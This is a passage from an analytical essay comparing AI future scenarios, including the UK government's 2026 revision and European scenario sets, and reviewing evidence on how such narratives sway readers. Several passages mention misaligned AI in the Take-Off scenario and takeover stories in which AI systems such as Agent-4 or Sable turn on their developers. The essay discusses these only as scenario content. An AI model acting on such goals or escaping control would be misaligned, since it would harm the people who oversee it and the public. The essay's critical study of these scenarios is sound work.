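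The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five rewritten scenarios and adds a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement. The office had previously treated this as part of the uncertainty about AI use, but AI can be widely used without displacing many workers. Six uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 64 combinations. The office reports no new round of elimination or voting, so the formal selection of scenarios dates largely from 2023.

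The table gives the 2026 scores, from 1 to 5. A high score for displacement means that AI replaces many workers.

| 2026 scenario | Closest earlier scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
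| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The largest change is in Take-Off, where the safety score fell from 4 to 1. The office merged it with an older scenario about unpredictable open-source AI and made misalignment a central theme. In Transformation Economy, adoption rose from 3 to 5, because companies have to use AI widely before it can displace many workers. Open Frontier's capability score fell from 3 to 1, but the scale also changed, so even a 1 now means AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026.

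The office listed its main changes and left the old version online, whereas few publishers of Covid-19 scenarios revisited theirs. The list contains a slip: it shows the access score in Slow Burn rising from 1 to 2, but the score in the scenario itself is 3.

### What a set of bad futures can't test

In the first version, the Government Office for Science deliberately left out new government action and any future that was "largely benign or favourable". Leaving out new action gives officials a baseline. If a scenario already contained a licensing law, a department couldn't use it to see what its own licensing law would add. This choice also ruled out favourable futures, because most of the experts the office consulted thought a good future would require intervention. The report described possible benefits, such as better public services and faster medical research, but not how they might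 come about. The office accepted that it was implausible for a government to do nothing until 2030.

The drawback of a set of mainly bad futures is that it favours cautious policies. Suppose a department is considering a rule that delays every new AI system by a year. The delay looks wise in a future where AI mostly causes harm. The department also needs a future in which AI is about to improve hospital care, so that it can count the patients who would have to wait for that improvement.

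The 2026 version still excludes British policy but no longer excludes favourable futures. In Augmented Growth, AI is mostly safe, real wages rise, unemployment stays stable and public services improve. This widens the range of scenarios but makes it harder to leave out British policy. The scenario relies on safety standards agreed by allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. British ministers would presumably have helped to agree those standards, and would have had to pay for AI in the health service. A department that tested a similar safety standard against Augmented Growth would find that the scenario already included much of the standard's effect. The Government Office for Science could solve this by listing the British actions on which the scenario depends.

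### Transformation Economy, link by link

In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work from 2029, and two American companies hold nearly the whole market. British employers automate many jobs, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and weak consumer spending cancels almost all the growth AI should have brought.

Citrini couldn't explain why the money saved on wages would go unspent. In the British scenario, much of the profit goes to American companies, which partly explains it. Money that leaves the country doesn't support British demand unless foreigners buy more British goods or assets. This could explain a slump in one country, but not a global one.

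The speed is harder to believe. If half of the displaced workers find new jobs, employers have to replace about 8% of all workers to raise unemployment by four percentage points. In the scenario, a change of roughly that size happens within two years. The office's own figures show that only about one British firm in four used AI in 2026. The scenario does explain why adoption could speed up, since new companies built around AI undercut those that are slow to adopt it.

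A larger problem is that the Government Office for Science doesn't adequately explain why the British economy does so much better in Take-Off than in Transformation Economy. AI displaces even more workers in Take-Off, but the economy booms because wealthy people spend freely and investors put large sums into British AI infrastructure. American companies own the leading systems in both scenarios, so profits should still leave the country in Take-Off. Expensive energy and slow planning decisions hold back British data centres in Transformation Economy but hardly matter in Take-Off. The office doesn't say what removed these obstacles, and its own rule excludes the most likely answer, a change in government policy.

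### Which scenarios events have overtaken

Plateau is no longer plausible as written. In the story, AI capability has levelled off by late 2026 and investors have stopped paying for larger training runs. But by November 2026, METR was measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the leading companies' revenue was growing rapidly. AI progress could still stall, but at a much higher level of capability, so the scenario would need a new beginning.

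The Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario has matched events best. In it, AI multiplies the overall pace of progress at leading companies by 1.5 in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic that October was 1.7. Events are behind the schedule of the Arms race scenario, in which China's AI companies join a single state consortium in the second half of 2026, but in reality they were still competing with one another.

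Within months of publication, events had made the slowest British scenarios look less plausible. At the lowest capability level, the Government Office for Science expects AI in 2030 to support scientific discoveries but not to "autonomously drive breakthroughs". In October 2026 an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The lowest level does allow for AI that beats experts where a computer can check the answer, but the office adds mathematics to its examples only at the middle level. The lowest level also includes programming tasks that take a person days, which METR's 27-hour time horizon already matches. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both put the slowdown after 2028, so for either to come true, AI would also have to make little progress in the two years before it.

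Even the middle trajectory, which the office calls a continuation of current trends, assumes a slowdown in software. The office reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a factor of 180, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, so the length doubled about every three months. Elsewhere the office gives a doubling time of seven months. The middle trajectory has AI completing tasks of a month or more by 2030. A working month of 160 hours is 3.7 doublings beyond 12 hours:

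3.7 × 3 months ≈ 11 months, or early 2027

3.7 × 7 months ≈ 26 months, or spring 2028

The office rightly warns that software tasks are a poor guide to messier work, so the middle scenarios may still describe 2030 well. But calling them "continuation" scenarios is misleading, at least for software.

Slow Burn has been more accurate about adoption, which in late 2026 still lagged far behind what AI could do. A future with very capable AI and slow adoption now looks more plausible than Slow Burn. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such a future in *AI as Normal Technology*, but neither set develops one. The office mentions the possibility when discussing limitations, but it gives at least 4 for adoption to every scenario that it gives 3 or more for capability. The European team dropped rapid uptake from its core factors because it expected uptake to depend heavily on capability.

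### Range against depth

A scenario set is most useful when readers can compare futures that differ in one important respect. The European set often allows this, since its paired endings share a beginning. The British set makes it harder because superhuman AI appears only in Take-Off, together with misalignment and an arms race. An official therefore can't tell how much of the danger would remain if countries cooperated or the AI were aligned.

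The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the 2026 futures to test its plans and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them. It treated advanced AI as certain and left out both futures in which progress slows. That may have been sensible, but it shows that people can use only part of the range a set of scenarios covers. The office doesn't name any policy that changed as a result.

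Covering a wide range of scenarios leaves less depth in each, particularly in the British set, which mostly describes the world in 2030 and includes little about how it got there. The first version had a section on turning points in 2025 for each scenario. The 2026 version replaces this with an outlook to 2040, so officials learn more about later consequences but less about when a decision could have changed them.

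The European stories do go year by year, but with ten endings to write, the team left some contradictions in place. Plateau assumes that AI hits "a hard ceiling", yet in its second ending a larger training run with a new method breaks through. In Take-off, the computing power used for training grows more than fivefold a year, while the accompanying projections by the Centre for Future Generations start from 3.5-fold growth. At that rate, the largest run would grow from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 to:

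4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5⁴ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁸

In the story, leading models pass 10²⁹ by the summer of 2028. That figure may combine several rounds of training, but the two growth rates would still be inconsistent.

Morphological analysis couldn't have caught most of these problems, because it also tests combinations of states rather than the steps between them. The finished Arms race story even contains a combination that the analysis had ruled out. In that story, both governments start large AI projects in 2026 because AI has become good at hacking, before the story gives any sign that AI has made research three times as fast. Formal methods gave both sets a wider range than any single story, but their authors still had to check each plot as carefully as a lone author would.

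### The verdicts

The grades for the British set apply to the 2026 version.

| Test | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Partly met: most events have causes, but one Plateau ending overturns the scenario's main assumption, and a small theft brings about worldwide cooperation | Partly met: the scenarios mostly hold together, but mass job losses stop British growth in one future and not in another, without enough explanation |
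| Driving uncertainties | Met: the paired endings show what different answers on progress, alignment and open models would change, although the set ties adoption to capability | Partly met: the office names six uncertainties, but shows superhuman AI only with misalignment and an arms race |
| Challenge | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met, through a plateau that events have since overtaken. Others: met, through detailed routes to rapid change | Readers who expected AI to transform the world soon: partly met, through the obstacles to adoption. Others: met, because it gave officials evidence for taking mass unemployment and misaligned AI by 2030 seriously |
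| Traceability | Partly met: the team discloses its assumptions and many of its choices, but some published rules are wrong and the final grouping is hard to follow | Partly met: the evidence and revisions are easy to find, but the office doesn't explain how it chose the 2026 combinations |
| Differentiation | Met: the scenarios differ in the pace of progress, who controls AI and how governments respond | Met: the scenarios differ in capability, access, security and effects on work |

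## Shared assumptions and effects on readers

A narrative can give readers good reason to question an assumption without changing anyone's mind. It can also question one assumption while repeating others that most AI narratives share, so several narratives read together may be less varied than they seem.

### What 81 papers leave unsaid

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic research, for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search produced 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

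Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, and treat success at games and tests as progress towards surpassing humans in general. A considerable share link loss of control to consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine would become conscious. The papers very often calculate when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, and Bareis and colleagues think these calculations make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discuss the money, chips, institutions and politics that AI depends on. In one exception, Thorstad argues that physical limits and declining research productivity would hold back any runaway growth in machine intelligence.

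The evidence Bareis and colleagues present doesn't support their strong conclusion that these futures are "wishful worries" that policymakers shouldn't prioritise. A paper that ignores electricity has a gap in its argument, but that doesn't show that electricity will run short. They also included only papers that focus mainly on existential risk, which would exclude a study of chip supply that never mentions extinction. They report their findings in words like "many" and "almost no" instead of numbers, so readers can't tell whether 20 or 60 of the papers rely on consciousness.

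The review covers none of the popular narratives, most of which are not peer-reviewed or came out after the search. Some of its findings apply to them and others don't:

| Assumption in the papers | In the popular narratives |
|---|---|
| AI and people are rivals, and tests show who is ahead | Common: *AI 2027* marks progress by when AI beats the best human coders and researchers |
| AI escapes control when it becomes conscious | Not needed: Agent-4, U3 and Sable are dangerous because of their goals and abilities |
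| Dates and odds can be calculated | Common in the AI Futures Project's work and in *Situational Awareness*, but not in *What failure looks like* |
| Control disappears suddenly | Mixed: Sable takes over quickly, while people in *Gradual Disempowerment* lose influence slowly |
| AI develops independently of chips, money and politics | Often rejected: *AI 2027* includes export controls, power supply, spies and a government committee |

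### What the narratives share

The popular narratives also share assumptions about which countries matter. In *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2040* and the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race scenario, the important contest is between the United States and China. Other countries mostly supply land, sign agreements or suffer the consequences. In one of the centre's other endings, however, Europe builds a competitor.

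A few companies also tend to decide what happens. OpenBrain and Galvanic each build the decisive AI system in their scenarios, and in the British government's Transformation Economy scenario, two American firms hold nearly the whole market. *AI 2040* has dozens of companies at the frontier, but only because a treaty helps the others catch up.

The public usually plays a small part in these scenarios. In *AI 2027*, public anger puts pressure on the committee, but only its ten members vote. In Citrini's crisis memo, millions of people suffer while Congress argues. *Gradual Disempowerment* takes public resistance more seriously but expects it to fail.

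Writers may share an assumption because it is true. Training a leading model takes huge sums of money and chips from a handful of factories, so hundreds of companies are unlikely to be competing at the front. But each assumption needs its own check. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo found a small lead among American companies, which fits scenarios in which a few companies compete, but not ones in which one company is far ahead.

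Agreement among the narratives is weaker evidence than it would be if their writers had worked independently. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Kokotajlo wrote, co-wrote or commented on *What 2026 Looks Like*, *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and he and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI.

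An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an assumption has an even chance of being true, and a writer would adopt it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One writer who adopts it makes the odds 2 to 1 in its favour. If five writers reach it independently, the odds multiply:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or a 97% chance that it is true

If the other four copied it from the first, the odds are still 2 to 1, or 67%. Most real cases fall in between. Agreement between opponents therefore deserves more weight. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about a great deal, so the two teams' shared forecast that AI would soon match experts on most existing tests was better evidence than the same forecast in two works by the AI Futures Project.

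### Why details persuade

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment on how people judge scenarios. They asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Some estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. A separate group of 245 students answered similar questions. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high answers.

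| Who answered | Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

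An outcome is always at least as likely as the same outcome with a particular cause, because the first includes every case of the second. Yet the forecasters' estimate was more than three times as high when the question mentioned Poland.

Adding a motive had a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank by likelihood what the police might conclude. When one option said he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did.

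This creates a problem for anyone who judges scenarios by their consistency. A takeover story needs to explain why the AI turns on its developers, but the explanation can also make the story seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman add that people tend to see an outcome as more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps than if it could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. A smooth path to superintelligence by 2027 would therefore tend to seem more likely than an equally probable delay, which might come from a war, a fire at a chip factory or a lawsuit.

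The experiment doesn't show that the people who read the longer versions made the error. Those who judged the diplomatic break alone may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. An AI scenario could likewise correct the estimate of a reader who had never considered how a takeover might happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

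### Taking part and reading

Most research on the benefits of scenarios concerns people who take part in planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied workshops in which American transport experts assessed proposed investments in ports, railways and roads for the next 30 years. Each expert read one of several scenarios beforehand, then at the workshop watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and divided 100 points among the investments. Afterwards, the experts heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

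The experts changed their recommendation, or their confidence in it, in 189 of 343 cases (55%) in the first workshop and 198 of 285 (69%) in the second. Their average confidence hardly changed, but they became more favourable to an investment if it did well in the scenario they had used, and less favourable if it did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments.

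The workshops had no comparison group without scenarios, and some people would have changed their answers anyway over a few days. But the researchers randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation, which makes it harder to dismiss the finding that their judgements moved towards the scenario they were assigned. If AI narratives have the same effect, an official who studies only *AI 2027* will tend to favour policies that work in that scenario. This is a practical reason to want alternatives with different structures.

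Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. Two gave conflicting results on whether scenarios raise or lower confidence. In the third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. The students also rated their decisions as better, but self-ratings don't show that the decisions were better.

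Reading a finished story online involves no group discussion or voting. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, considers workshops and role-play the most promising ways to explore what AI might do. He argues that fiction has to entertain, tends to give AI a body such as a robot's, and represents some groups poorly, and that its writers rarely face consequences for misleading people. The popular AI narratives avoid some of these faults. Agent-4, an AI in *AI 2027*, has no body, and the AI Futures Project grades its own predictions. But Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging. Avin's chapter also led to a role-playing game about AI, so he had an interest in the method he recommends.

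In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly compared writing about a possible future with reading about one. In one experiment, 1,007 people considered cuts or changes to science funding, and in another, 894 considered attacks on satellites. Some worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives in such a future, some read a short account by an expert, and some wrote about an unrelated topic. The table shows how much closer the risk felt to those who wrote about their own lives, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

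| Topic | Compared with readers | Compared with people who wrote about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Subtracting the first column from the second suggests that reading alone raised closeness by about 0.44 and 0.52, more than half of the full effect. So readers respond to finished stories, though less than people who help write them. The stories were also personal, which may matter more than writing them. People can also feel closer to a risk without thinking it more likely.

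### Experiments with readers of AI texts

The closest thing to a direct test of a popular AI narrative is a survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was from *Situational Awareness*, two were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the technologist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

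Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the experts reacted to all four texts in much the same way. Field suggests that they already held firm and coherent views. But only 87 of them got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. By a common rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two groups needs 16 ÷ *d*² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. With 22 people:

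*d* = √(16 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.85

Asking the same people twice makes a survey somewhat more sensitive than this, but Field could still easily have missed an effect as large as the difference between writing and reading in the science-funding experiment.

Members of the public may be easier to influence. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave one group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. After reading them, the 97 people included in the analysis had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The results were inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to the takeover scenarios.

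The change in opinion about society is more reliable than the change in opinion about safety testing. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading and didn't vary which set came first, so the difference in questions could explain part of the shift. The excerpts were also articles rather than stories.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

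The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

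The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, about half of the 180 attendees are missing from the results, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey is decent evidence that the event changed some newcomers' views that evening, but it doesn't show how long the change lasted or whether the Sable story contributed to it.

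Changing the date of a scenario may have little effect on how worried readers are. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey from March 2024 in which people read that AI would threaten many jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the late one. The AI Futures Project and its critics have argued at length about a difference of a few years. That difference matters for planning but may matter much less to how worried ordinary readers feel.

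### Officials and investors

The evidence that AI narratives influence people in power is anecdotal. The AI Futures Project says it talks to people in government, although reaching powerful groups is a lower priority for it than being right and explaining its ideas to a wide audience. Officials can agree to a meeting without changing any policy as a result. The British health department's use of scenarios is better documented, but those scenarios came from a set made for officials. Investors sold shares after Citrini's memo, but they may have had other reasons.

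Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk already shapes policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that also helped to draft a Californian bill on AI safety, which the state's governor rejected. These are examples of influence through a one-sentence statement and lobbying, and they don't show that a story persuaded anyone.

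Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning officials to read *AI 2027*, *AI as Normal Technology* or an unrelated text, then asking them some months later how likely they think a takeover is and which policies they support. The answers about policy would matter more, because an official can become more worried without doing anything differently.

### Forecasts that help to come true

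A forecast can also change events by changing what companies and governments expect. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the pace at which computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its plans. Gordon Moore, who made the observation, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace.

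Forecasts of AGI could influence its development. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. A shared timetable could also help governments and researchers prepare regulation and safety work in time.

A forecast of an AI race can fulfil itself more easily than a forecast of the agreement in *AI 2040*. A government that believes a race is coming can start one alone, but the agreement needs two governments to act together.

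A small experiment hints that stories about conflict might also have the opposite effect. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommend a military strike because China is about to hand control of its armed forces to a rapidly improving AI. Their estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the others'. For example, they gave a mutual pause in AI development a 19% chance, while the others gave it 13%. But expecting cooperation is different from supporting it, and 38% of those who read the story authorised the strike.

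Self-fulfilling forecasts also make a good track record harder to interpret. If investors pay for data centres partly because they believed a forecast of rapid progress, AI may improve as fast as predicted even if the reasoning behind the forecast was poor.
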